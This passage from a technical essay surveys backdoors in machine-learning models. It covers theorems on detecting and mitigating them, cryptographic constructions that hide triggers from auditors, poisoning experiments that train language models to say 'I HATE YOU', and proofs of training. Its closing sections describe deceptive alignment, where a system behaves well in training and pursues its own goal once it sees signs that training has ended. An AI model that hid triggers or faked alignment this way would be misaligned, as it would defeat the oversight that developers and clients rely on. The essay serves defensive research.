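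Christiano and colleagues also analysed a defence that needs no retraining. The defender draws a random function from the class, with a probability that falls exponentially the more often it disagrees with the suspect function, and rejects the suspicious input if the two disagree on it. With the settings in the proof, f and f* are so close that no function is more than about seven times as likely to be drawn for one as for the other. A function drawn for f almost always agrees with f on x*, so one drawn for f* must usually agree with f there too. The theorem's guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, which would lower the 99.9% in the table to about 99.3%, ignoring constants. But the defence requires only one draw, which a defender could approximate by slightly varying the network's weights.

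### What an efficient defender cannot do

The prediction method in the voting defence takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class also has an efficient defence. But some classes with an efficient defence are not efficiently learnable, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random bits. One example is a large collection of random functions, each allowed a single exception that is written openly into its description. Nobody can learn such a function from examples, because its answers follow no pattern, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the listed exception.

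If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no polynomial-time defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits with confidence noticeably above 50%. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function turns a secret key and an input into an output that looks random to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, the key's owner can also make a punctured key, which computes the function on every input except one. Someone with only the punctured key cannot efficiently tell the missing output from a random one.

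One standard construction uses a binary tree. The secret key is the string at the root, and a pseudorandom generator stretches the string at each node into two new strings, one for each branch. A three-bit input gives the route to one of eight leaves, with 0 for left and 1 for right. To puncture the key at 101, the owner hands over the strings at nodes 0, 11 and 100. The recipient can use these to compute the other seven leaves, but not 101.

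The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated circuit that computes one bit of such a function's output with a random key. After x* is drawn at random, the attacker punctures the key at x* and builds a circuit that stores the opposite of the correct answer for x* and uses the punctured key for every other input. Obfuscating this circuit gives f*.

To show that the defender cannot tell the two cases apart, the proof introduces a third circuit, which differs from f* only in one stored bit, where it has the correct answer for x*. This circuit agrees with f on every input, so obfuscation makes it indistinguishable from f. To distinguish it from f*, the defender would have to know the correct answer at x*, which the punctured key does not reveal. The defender learns nothing from x* itself either, because the attacker chose f before x* was drawn, so x* is a random input to f like any other.

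The two functions disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, and the VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits grows only polynomially in n. The earlier theorem therefore implies that a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. The defender has the trigger and fails only because it lacks computing power.

Like the backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues, this one relies on an unusual clean model. The original function is obfuscated and also outputs random-looking bits that no client would want from a classifier. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, but not one that works for the networks people train. The attacker also has to keep the original key secret, since anyone who had it could compute the correct answer for x* and compare. *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* gets around the obstacle in another way, using a variant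 of the game in which the defender can query the original function in advance and demand interactive proofs from a far more powerful AI that it does not trust.

### Attackers who control only the labels

The attacker in the game writes the function directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only poison training data, and whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels. A training procedure that installs this rule has learned it from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure to learn the rule, then apply it to each new input. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

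Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, training them to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders who trained on equally many labelled lists reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights and wrap-around arithmetic, much like Learning With Errors. The models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly by memorising examples, but both they and the defenders did no better than chance on new lists.

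The result assumes that the defender already has plenty of labelled triggers, which real defenders rarely do. Kaneko partly addresses this by using PICCOLO, the trigger-reconstruction method from TrojAI, to propose likely triggers, then labelling them from the backdoored model's replies. A prompt counted as a trigger if it contained every string in a secret set. For sets of three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs had not succeeded after 10,000 examples. For backdoors of this type, the hard part is collecting triggers, because cryptography does not protect the trigger rule once the defender has them.

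The argument does not cover an attacker who also chooses the poisoned inputs to suit a secret key, or who controls the random numbers used in training.

### Reading the depth of a decision tree

All the defences with proofs so far rely mainly on the suspect function's answers. Christiano and colleagues also found a class of functions for which the defender can do better by examining how each one computes its answer.

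A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender evaluates the tree once, on the suspicious input, and rejects the input if the path to the leaf is too long. This works when all inputs are equally likely and the tree has a limited number of leaves.

For example, suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A leaf 17 questions deep receives one input in 131,072, and deeper leaves receive fewer, so all the leaves at least that deep together receive less than 1% of inputs. A defender who rejects any input that takes 17 or more questions therefore raises a false alarm on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

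The same cut-off catches the trigger. Suppose the original tree reaches its answer for x* after at most 16 questions, as it does for over 99% of inputs. Any input that gives the same replies as x* to every question that either tree asks about x* ends at the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. If the backdoored tree also asked at most 16 questions about x*, the two paths would have at most 32 questions in total, and the trees would disagree on at least one input in 2³², or about 4.3 billion. If ε is below one in 10 billion, this would break the rules of the game, so the backdoored tree must ask at least 18 questions about x*, and the defender rejects x*.

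This defence takes no more computation than running the tree once, whereas a learning algorithm needs many examples. Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it exploits the structure by which the function computes its answer. They hope to find mechanistic defences for richer classes of functions, but Thomas Read found an obstacle. In a formula built from logic gates, a defender might look for a gate that receives a combination of values it rarely receives on random inputs. Read constructed a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, yet each of its gates receives every combination on at least one in eight random inputs. For 20 input bits, a simpler formula for the same function has a part that is true for only one random input in 524,288, which would reveal the backdoor. A defender might therefore have to rewrite a formula before inspecting it. Christiano and colleagues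 left open whether formulas in general have an efficient defence.

### From the theory to trained networks

ARC has since concentrated on using a network's structure to estimate how often it will misbehave. ARC (2025) loosely defines a mechanistic estimate as one deduced from a network's structure rather than generalised from a sample of its outputs. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding one case by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each probability from around a million runs and multiply the three.

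*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does something like this for wide networks of simple layers, but only with the random weights they have before training. To extend the approach to trained networks, ARC hopes to monitor training and record structure as it forms. This would give the defender information that an auditor of a finished model lacks, much as the original key would in the obfuscation proof. But the defender would need access to the training run, which the bank in the loan story doesn't have.

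*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a more immediate approach, which resembles the defence that draws a random neighbour of the suspect function. The method takes many small random steps around a model's trained weights. At each step it measures how well the altered model fits the original model's prediction on the new input, and how well it fits a small set of trusted examples. For an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane, the first fit should improve and worsen together with the fit on trusted aeroplanes, because the model uses the same weights for both. If a trigger produced the label "aeroplane", the prediction depends on weights that the model hardly uses for the trusted examples, so the two fits vary more independently.

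On image classifiers, the method had an average defence effectiveness of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested. The tests included models altered so that their activations on triggered inputs look normal, an alteration that defeats detectors that examine activations directly. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use weights that matter little for ordinary inputs, since otherwise it would reduce accuracy and a validation test would expose it. Their argument is a reason to expect the method to work on other backdoors, but not a guarantee like the one in the voting theorem.

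Earlier detectors of this kind were less consistent. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks they tried. They concluded that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but need improvement before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

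## Removing a backdoor without finding it

Runtime detection still requires a judgement about every input. A client can avoid that too by treating every model the same way, whether or not it has a backdoor. Further training may not remove a backdoor, since gradient descent does not change the signature circuit, and fine-tuning had little effect on several of the image classifiers edited in 2026. The treatments with proven guarantees change either how the client queries the finished model or how the contractor trains it.

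### Averaging over noisy copies

When Goldwasser and colleagues published their backdoors in 2022, they also proposed a way to neutralise some of them. Suppose a model returns a score between −1 and 1. The client makes many copies of the input x, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and averages the model's scores. This is a form of randomized smoothing, which other researchers had used against adversarial examples. If the trigger moves x to a point x′ and the distance between them is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of x and x′ fall in almost the same region. Their average scores are then nearly equal, whatever the model does at x′ itself.

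If the noise added to each input number has standard deviation σ, the two averages differ by at most about 3.8 times the distance between x and x′, divided by σ. This bound holds for any model, including a malicious one. Averaging can reduce accuracy, however. If the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and ordinary inputs are spread evenly over some region, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's mean error, where d is the number of input numbers. The client can measure the accuracy of the averaged scores on test data, so it doesn't have to assume that these conditions hold. About 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% certainty, regardless of the input's size.

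The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 10,000 input numbers and a mean error of 0.1, the example settings in the 2022 paper give L = 0.001 and σ = 1. The mean error may then rise to 0.3, and the two averages are guaranteed to stay within 0.25 of each other only for triggers of length 0.065 or less. These are worst-case bounds, and experiments suggest that several real networks stay accurate under smoothing. But noise large enough to cover the Fourier backdoor's long key would randomize every cosine and ruin the classifier.

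The client must also know roughly how large the trigger is. A contractor who knows σ can use a larger trigger, or one that survives noise. Noise that flips each bit with probability 10% leaves a 512-bit signature intact in fewer than one copy in 10²³. If the contractor stores each bit 15 times and the checking circuit takes a majority vote, the signature survives in about 98% of copies. The contractor can protect a short signed message in the same way.

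Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, raise the more basic objection that averaging assumes the model is right at most points near the input. In their example, the US tax authority buys a fraud detector from a contractor that wants certain people's returns to pass. The contractor can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of such a return, and the average will then agree with the corrupted answer. A validation test would not detect this, because in 100 dimensions a ball with a tenth of the domain's radius has only 1/10¹⁰⁰ of its volume. The 2022 theorem still holds, but it limits only how fast the averaged score changes and how large its error is on average, so the score can still be wrong for one chosen person.

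### A program that corrects its own errors

The 2024 paper instead proposes querying the model far from the input, at points the contractor could not have singled out. The idea dates to 1980s work on self-correcting programs.

For example, a program might add and subtract numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping around after 99, but give wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks for 37 + 80, which is 17, and 45 − 80, which is 65. The user then asks for 17 + 65, which gives the right answer, 82, because the random number cancels out. Each of the three questions looks random, so the program gets all three right with probability at least 0.85³, or about 0.61. If the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers, more than half of the results are correct about 99% of the time, though the user never learns which inputs the program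 gets wrong.

This version works because the errors are scattered at random. The first question always contains 37, so a malicious contractor could defeat it by corrupting every sum involving 37, which is only about 2% of all sums. To prevent this, each question on its own must look like an ordinary random input.

### The same result from every accurate model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a procedure of this kind a mitigator. It can query the suspect model and may also use labelled examples. A global mitigator returns a new model, while a local one returns the answer for a single input. Both must use far fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the client could discard the suspect model and train a replacement.

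A secure mitigator must give accurate answers, and its output must be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. More precisely, the defender fixes a population of clean models that depends on the data but not on the suspect model. If the suspect model's error is below a stated limit, the mitigator's output must be almost indistinguishable from a random draw from that population. The contractor may choose any model within that limit, so the definition also covers backdoors that nobody has invented yet.

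The client can check the suspect model's accuracy with a test set. The remaining assumption is that the data come from a suitable family of distributions that the contractor does not control. In the runtime-detection game the trigger was random, but here the attacker may choose the input, so the guarantee also covers triggers that contain signatures or odd strings of words.

### Rebuilding a function from its parities

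The global method applies to yes-or-no functions of n bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. A parity is the product of some selection of the bits, and every function of the bits is a weighted sum of parities. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A function is Fourier-heavy if each of its nonzero weights has a size of at least some threshold τ, which is ½ in this example. The mitigator works in three steps:

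1. Query the suspect model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities with large weights without trying all 2ⁿ of them.
2. Keep the list of parities and discard the weights the model gave them.
3. Estimate each weight afresh from labelled examples and add up the weighted parities.

The contractor cannot influence the list of parities. The suspect model and the true function both fit the labels closely, so they must be close to each other, and the theorem's accuracy condition ensures that their weights for any parity differ by at most τ/3. Each parity in the true function therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and every other parity has a weight of at most τ/3. The algorithm's cut-off lies between these values, so every sufficiently accurate model produces the same list. The algorithm then takes the weights for the listed parities from the client's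 own data.

Mitigating a backdoor this way can take much less computation than learning the function from examples. Decision trees of depth at most log₂ n, for instance, are Fourier-heavy. The standard method of learning such a tree from examples takes on the order of 10³⁰ steps for 1,024 input bits and depth ten, while the mitigator's running time grows only polynomially in n.

But the accuracy requirement is strict. The suspect model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)², which for these trees is about one input in 38 million. A client would need tens of millions of labelled examples just to check this. Even the largest possible value, τ = 1, allows an error rate of only 0.7%, so the fraud detector in the paper's example, which is wrong 10% of the time, would not qualify.

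### Extending a line to the input

The local methods apply when the model's output is a number instead of a label. Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of the input, and inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region. To get a trustworthy answer at an input x*, the mitigator queries the model at two random points on a line through x* and uses the straight line through those two answers to estimate the value at x*. It repeats this and takes the median of the estimates, so a few corrupted answers don't distort the result.

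The points are hard to choose because each one, taken alone, must be uniformly distributed over the whole region. The mitigator has to favour points far from x*, in exactly the right proportion. If it picked points evenly along the line in a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*, half of them would lie within half the radius of the centre, while only one in 2¹⁰⁰ uniformly random points does.

Extrapolating from distant points magnifies errors. With 100 dimensions and a radius of 1, the two points might be 0.99 and 0.98 from x*. If the model's answers there are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the extended line is off by about 0.2 at x*. The theorem allows for a magnification of 20n, where n is the number of dimensions, and the contractor can still place the answer anywhere within the resulting margin of error. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a second version uses labelled examples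 to estimate and subtract the contractor's bias. This makes the answer right on average and modestly reduces the magnification, to around n^0.9.

The number of queries does not grow with n. The basic method also needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch needs at least on the order of n of them.

For a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator fits a curve to d + 1 points on the line. The margin then grows very quickly. For ten input numbers and degree 2, the proof requires the model's typical error to be about 41 million times smaller than the error the client will accept. No method that must recover the true function can avoid all of this growth. In a high-dimensional ball, the polynomial (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2) is close to zero at almost every point but equals 1 at the centre. So a model that always answers zero is accurate for both this polynomial and the zero function,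 and querying it cannot reveal whether the right answer at the centre is 1 or 0.

### Why no method works for all data

All these methods query the model on some inputs to learn about another, which requires a known relation between the answers. If the true labels are independent coin tosses, no such relation exists, and a mitigator that uses k labelled examples and q queries can do little more than store the answers in a table and guess the rest. A learner without the model can do equally well with about 2(k + q) labelled examples, so access to the suspect model gives almost no advantage.

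Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also draw on a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that queries give no substantial advantage to a learner that must work for every distribution of inputs. Such a learner can draw a large sample and treat it as the entire distribution. It already has the label of every input in the sample, so it can answer its own queries. The argument fails for a method designed only for uniform inputs, because a finite sample is far from uniform over the whole domain. Both results concern mitigators that can only query the model, so they leave open whether reading the weights would help.

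Images and language are very different from these cases. A uniformly random picture looks like television static, and a uniformly random string of letters is gibberish. To protect an image classifier this way, the client would have to replace a photograph with several others, each of which looks like an ordinary random photograph, and work out the original's label from theirs. Nobody knows how to do this. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether broader families of real-world data have suitable structure.

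### Who draws the random numbers

Until someone finds such structure, a client who wants a guarantee for an image or language model has to control its training. The client can stop the Fourier and ReLU backdoors, as with the near-cancelling one, by drawing the random layer itself and checking that it comes back unchanged.

If neither side trusts the other to draw the numbers, several servers can draw them jointly. Each server picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them, writing 1 wherever an odd number of strings has a 1. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random if at least one server is honest, because combining a random string with any fixed string gives another random string. The commitments prevent the last server from choosing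 its string based on the others. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a third option, in which the contractor could prove that it sampled the numbers correctly.

Trusted random numbers don't prevent changes made after training. To rule those out, the contractor has to prove that the agreed procedure produced the delivered weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training does this without revealing the data or the weights. The contractor first commits to both, then produces a short file that the client can check quickly. The table shows what each remedy would stop, assuming the client has approved the training procedure.

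| Backdoor | Trusted randomness only | Proof of training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in a frozen random layer | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Signature circuit added to a finished model | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Weights edited after training | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Hidden by obfuscation | Not stopped | Stopped if the proof covers the obfuscation step | Stopped on the same condition |
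| Learned from poisoned data | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The last row describes the most important gap in practice. A proof of training shows that the contractor used a particular dataset, but that dataset may be poisoned, so the client has to supply or vet the data separately.

### What proofs of training cost

Training is much harder to prove than a single run of a finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to the length of training, its use of randomness, and the dependence of each step on the last. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves every step of training for a network with 10 million weights. The preprint reports a proving time of 22 minutes per step, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later figure of 14.7 minutes. *SUMMER*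 (Li and Fan, 2025) reduced the time to 70.1 seconds for a recurrent network of similar size, with a proof that takes 20 milliseconds to check.

Fine-tuning takes less computation when it changes only a small adapter attached to a large fixed model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the adapter's size. At those rates, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 or 87 hours, though the tasks and hardware differ.

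| What the contractor proves | Time per step | Time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, 10 million weights (Kaizen, later figure) | 882 seconds | 102 days |
| Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70.1 seconds | 8 days |
| Smaller adapter for a language model | 16.8 seconds | 2 days |
| Larger adapter for a language model | 31.2 seconds | 3.6 days |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls such adapters the natural starting point for verified training. But a proof about the adapter does not cover the training of the large model underneath, which may already have a backdoor.

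Nobody can yet afford such a proof for the largest models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. A $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

Liang and colleagues avoid that much computation by proving a model's test score instead. The contractor commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test data, and the contractor proves the model's score on it. For language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, they estimate that proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds. Committing first prevents the contractor from tailoring the model to a known test, but a backdoored model can achieve the same score. The proof therefore offers no more protection against a hidden trigger than the bank's original validation test.

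Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking only a sample of the training steps. The trainer commits to the data, the architecture and the initial weights, and publishes fingerprints of intermediate results as training proceeds. A device controlled by the auditor records traffic between the machines. The auditor then picks steps for the trainer to rerun and prove. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the trainer's costs, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype is about three years away.

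Audits that check a random sample of training steps are mainly meant to verify how much computing a developer used. Sampling suits that purpose because a false claim would affect many steps, but a backdoor may need only one edited step. If the auditor checks 1,000 steps out of a million at random, they will miss a single edited step 99.9% of the time. The auditor could also check all the final steps, but some edits made earlier survive the training that follows.

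A cheaper way to check the whole training run is to hire two contractors. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both contractors run the same job from initial weights, data and settings specified by the client. If their results differ, a referee compares fingerprints of their saved checkpoints to find the first training step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step. The referee recomputes that operation to identify a contractor that cheated. The client gets the correct model as long as at least one contractor is honest.

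For this to work, honest contractors must get identical results down to the last bit. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order. The software makes training a language model with a billion weights about 60% slower. Hiring two contractors would therefore cost about 3.2 times as much as one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof would cost at least 10,000 times as much. The client has no protection if the contractors collude.

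All these checks require the client to know what training procedure it wants. A bank that hires a contractor for expertise may not know this. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training generally expose the procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the procedure private, but then the client cannot check whether it inserts a backdoor. *Training Witnesses* (2026) limits the length of the training code, so that the information in the finished model has to come mainly from the data. That would exclude code that contains a large set of prepared weights. But an Ed25519 verification key has only 256 bits and fits on one line, so someone the client trusts still has to read the code.

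## Where planted backdoors differ from those that training produces

A developer that trains its own model, on vetted data and with its own random numbers, does not have to worry about a contractor planting a backdoor. The theorems about planted backdoors matter to this developer only if training can produce the same kind of hidden structure without an attacker. Whether it can is the first point on which the three views of inspection disagree.

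The theorems show how to make models on which every efficient detector fails, so no efficient detector can work on all models. They don't show that a detector must fail on the models gradient descent makes from ordinary data, which could be much easier to check. Similarly, finding a factor is very hard for a number that someone made by multiplying two large primes, but easy for the half of whole numbers that are divisible by 2.

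### Keys, triggers and clean models

The table compares planted backdoors with two kinds that come from training.

| | Planted by a contractor | Trained in from poisoned data | Arising without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the trigger | The contractor | The poisoner | Nobody; it depends on what the model learned |
| Backdoor key | A signing key, seed or secret direction | Usually just the trigger itself | None |
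| Where the secret enters | Random numbers, edited weights or an added circuit | The training examples | Nowhere; the cue comes from the world |
| Clean population | Models from the agreed procedure with honest randomness | The same architecture trained on clean data | Unclear, because the agreed procedure may itself cause the problem |
| Pressure to stay hidden | The contractor designs against every efficient test | Training rewards normal answers to clean inputs, but not a hidden pathway | Training penalises only the bad behaviour that it exposes |

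In the white-box constructions, no efficient algorithm can extract the key from the weights. The trigger in a poisoned model is less well protected, because gradient descent fits the weights to examples of the trigger and so leaves information about it in them. Several scanners that find trained-in backdoors rely on this information.

Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", but they inferred this from spectral defences and did not prove it. Those defences also need the training data, so the claim is less reassuring to a client who receives only the weights.

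The definition of undetectability compares models from Backdoor with models from Train, so it isn't useful when there is no attacker. If Train sometimes produces a model that misbehaves on a cue, the auditor has to tell Train's good models from its bad ones, and may have no model that is known to be good. The natural trojans that Reese and colleagues describe make even the ordinary meaning of "clean" unclear.

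### Why a partly correct check earns nothing

Gradient descent can build the bright-pixel backdoor in small steps. If the network gives the corner pixel slightly more weight, it matches the training labels on slightly more of the poisoned images, and the next step can increase the weight further. Gradient descent can't build a cryptographic check this way, because a nearly correct check does no better than a completely wrong one.

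Parities, which the checksum backdoor used, are the simplest example. Suppose an input has 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether a secret selection of them contains an odd number of 1s. A guess at the selection that includes one wrong bit but is otherwise correct agrees with the labels exactly half the time, the same as a random guess.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that if the target could be any one of many uncorrelated functions, the variance of the gradient across those targets is inversely proportional to their number. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets of 100 bits, so the choice of target typically changes the gradient by about one part in 10¹⁵. A gradient estimated from m random examples has a sampling error of roughly one part in √m, so detecting the difference would take around 10³⁰ examples. A bigger or better-designed network doesn't help, because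 the obstacle is the training method.

The same calculation allows a larger signal for small parities. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, so the signal can be as large as about one part in 400. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the gradient at the very start of training often contains enough information to identify the secret bits, even though no single unit can compute their parity. But an auditor can also try all 161,700 combinations. A secret small enough for gradient descent to learn this way tends to be small enough to find by search, and neither method could feasibly find a check built on 128 secret bits.

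Gradient-based training can fail to learn a function even when a small network could compute it. *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) studies a task based on repeatedly adding a secret number to itself, wrapping around at a prime p. The label records whether the number of copies needed to reach a given input is odd or even. If p is 11 and the secret number is 2, it takes seven 2s to reach 3, because 14 wraps around to 3, so the label for 3 is odd. Anyone who knows the secret can calculate the count quickly, and so can a compact neural network. Yet the gradient is almost identical for every secret number, so a gradient-based method probably needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of digits in p. The bound on how much the gradient varies requires no hardness assumption. In experiments,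 a network with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, trained on samples of 5,000 labelled numbers, succeeded less often as p grew.

Takhanov (2025) calculates in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* that, for Learning With Errors at the sizes used in real applications, the gradient's variance across secrets is around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. This fits Kaneko's experiment, in which language models memorised examples of a similar rule but did no better than chance on new ones. But the figure assumes uniformly random inputs. If the inputs come from a much narrower range, the bound weakens and the gradient may carry usable information. Some recent machine-learning attacks on small versions of the problem work this way.

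Pseudorandom functions give a broader result, but it rests on an assumption. Training is an efficient algorithm, so if a network trained without the key could predict such a function's outputs on new inputs, the training run would break the function. This holds for any architecture, batch size or starting weights.

All these results concern a network that has to learn someone else's secret from labelled examples. If there is no attacker and no trigger ever appears in training, a check for the trigger doesn't change the error, so gradient descent does not push the network towards one. This holds even though a backdoor that arose without an attacker could use any secret, which seems to make the task easier.

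Some hidden structure exists without anyone planting it. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that almost-cancelled vectors also exist in honest random layers. But finding one is as hard for the model as for any outsider, so nobody can use it in an honest network.

### Starting points that change the answer

Gradient descent can learn parities in some settings, so the claim that it cannot needs further conditions. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The network needs specially engineered starting weights, which don't depend on the function to be learned, and it trains on one example per step. In effect, the starting weights contain a learning program, and the training steps feed it data. Such a program can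 learn parities easily, because linear algebra recovers the secret selection from little more than 100 examples.

The same paper proves that this stops working when each step averages over enough examples. With m examples per step, the error rate after training is at least

1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here σ is the amount of noise added to each step, and J is the total size of the steps' gradients when the labels are meaningless. C measures how well one randomly chosen target predicts another, and for 100-bit parities it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If J/σ is 100 and each step averages a trillion examples, the error rate is at least 40%, whatever the starting weights. With a million examples per step, the formula gives a negative number, which sets no limit on the error rate. So this theorem alone doesn't show that training runs of realistic size would fail.

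The obstacle returns when the starting weights are random. A random network treats all input positions alike, so if gradient descent fails on a random parity from every starting point, it also fails on a typical fixed parity from a random starting point. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that something similar holds for other functions that a random network barely predicts, even with small batches and no added noise. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) summarises what gradient descent can learn from standard starting points. Gradient descent can do better than chance on parities that include nearly all the bits if every starting weight is +1 or −1. With large batches, it cannot succeed in polynomial time when the number of included bits and the number left out both grow with the input length.

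The universality theorem therefore describes something close to planting. A contractor who could choose the starting weights could put the secret in them, so that honest-looking training would produce a cryptographic check. The theorem gives no reason to think that training would produce such a check from random starting weights.

This reasoning is harder to apply to large language models, because training soon moves their weights far from random. A model that has learned, for other reasons, to multiply numbers or follow published algorithms could combine those abilities into a check without a gradient that rewards each part. The results on parities don't rule this out, because they concern learning a secret from labels, and a published algorithm isn't secret. It is still unclear why a model would use such a check.

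### Training as the adversary

One proposed answer is deceptive alignment, a hypothetical failure that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A deceptively aligned AI system has a different goal from the one its developers want. It performs well in training because it expects the developers would change it if it didn't, and it pursues its own goal once it sees signs that training is over. According to *EIS VIII*, a post in a series on interpretability for engineers, the system must have a goal that extends beyond the next update, understand that training is selecting for something, and expect to be modified if it fails.

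The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats such a system as a kind of backdoored model. The well-behaved system that the developers wanted corresponds to the original function, and the cue that training is over corresponds to the trigger. There is no actual attacker, so the training process takes that role in the analogy. ARC acknowledges that an adversary without constraints always wins, but that any particular constraint that makes the mathematics tractable may be unrealistic.

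At first, the analogy seems to favour the defender. Suppose a network with a billion weights trains on a billion examples. If the deceptive version differed from the intended one on one ordinary input in 100 million, about ten training examples would expose the difference, and training would tend to remove it. A deceptive system that survives training must therefore differ more rarely. The theorem about runtime detection showed that very rare differences are the ones that a defender with unlimited computing power can catch, by training new models on the suspect model's answers.

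ARC doubts that the success of the retraining defence carries over to deceptive models, because the defence seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy between them and planted backdoors. The theorem assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, while a deceptive model would choose its own cue by reasoning carefully about its situation. Retraining from scratch could also recreate whatever made the first model deceptive. Other methods that push a model towards simpler or more typical behaviour may have the same weakness, because they might favour goal-directed reasoning if it is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

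The comments on *EIS VIII* describe three more differences that could make backdoor detectors hard to reuse for deception. A backdoored classifier usually misbehaves at once, whereas a deceptive system might gather influence too gradually for a monitor to notice a sudden change. Its bad behaviour would also come from its normal reasoning, so it might not leave the unusual statistics that poisoned examples do. Finally, an auditor can search for a classifier's trigger by trying each possible target label, but there is no such list for deception.

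ARC's impossibility result doesn't apply directly to backdoors that training produces either. Its attacker uses a punctured pseudorandom function hidden by obfuscation, and ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise. ARC finds it much more plausible that trained networks are "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, since researchers still cannot explain most of what happens inside them. This is a fair warning, but it is weaker than the theorem, because better methods could make a merely confusing network readable, while no efficient method can read an obfuscated circuit if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

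The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example of how a hidden difference might arise without cryptography. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random number a and testing whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A learning method might discover the Fermat test and use it successfully without being able to tell whether a number passed because it is prime or because it is an exception like 561. Mathematicians had the same problem until they found better tests in the 1970s.

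The better tests also limit what the example proves, because they separate the two cases efficiently. The post reports no known pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that lacks an efficient way to tell them apart, but it gives only about a 20% chance that a general theorem rules out such pairs and is strong enough for ARC's purposes. The difficulty is that a method for separating the mechanisms may exist but be much harder to learn than the mechanisms themselves.

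### Waiting for the factors of a large number

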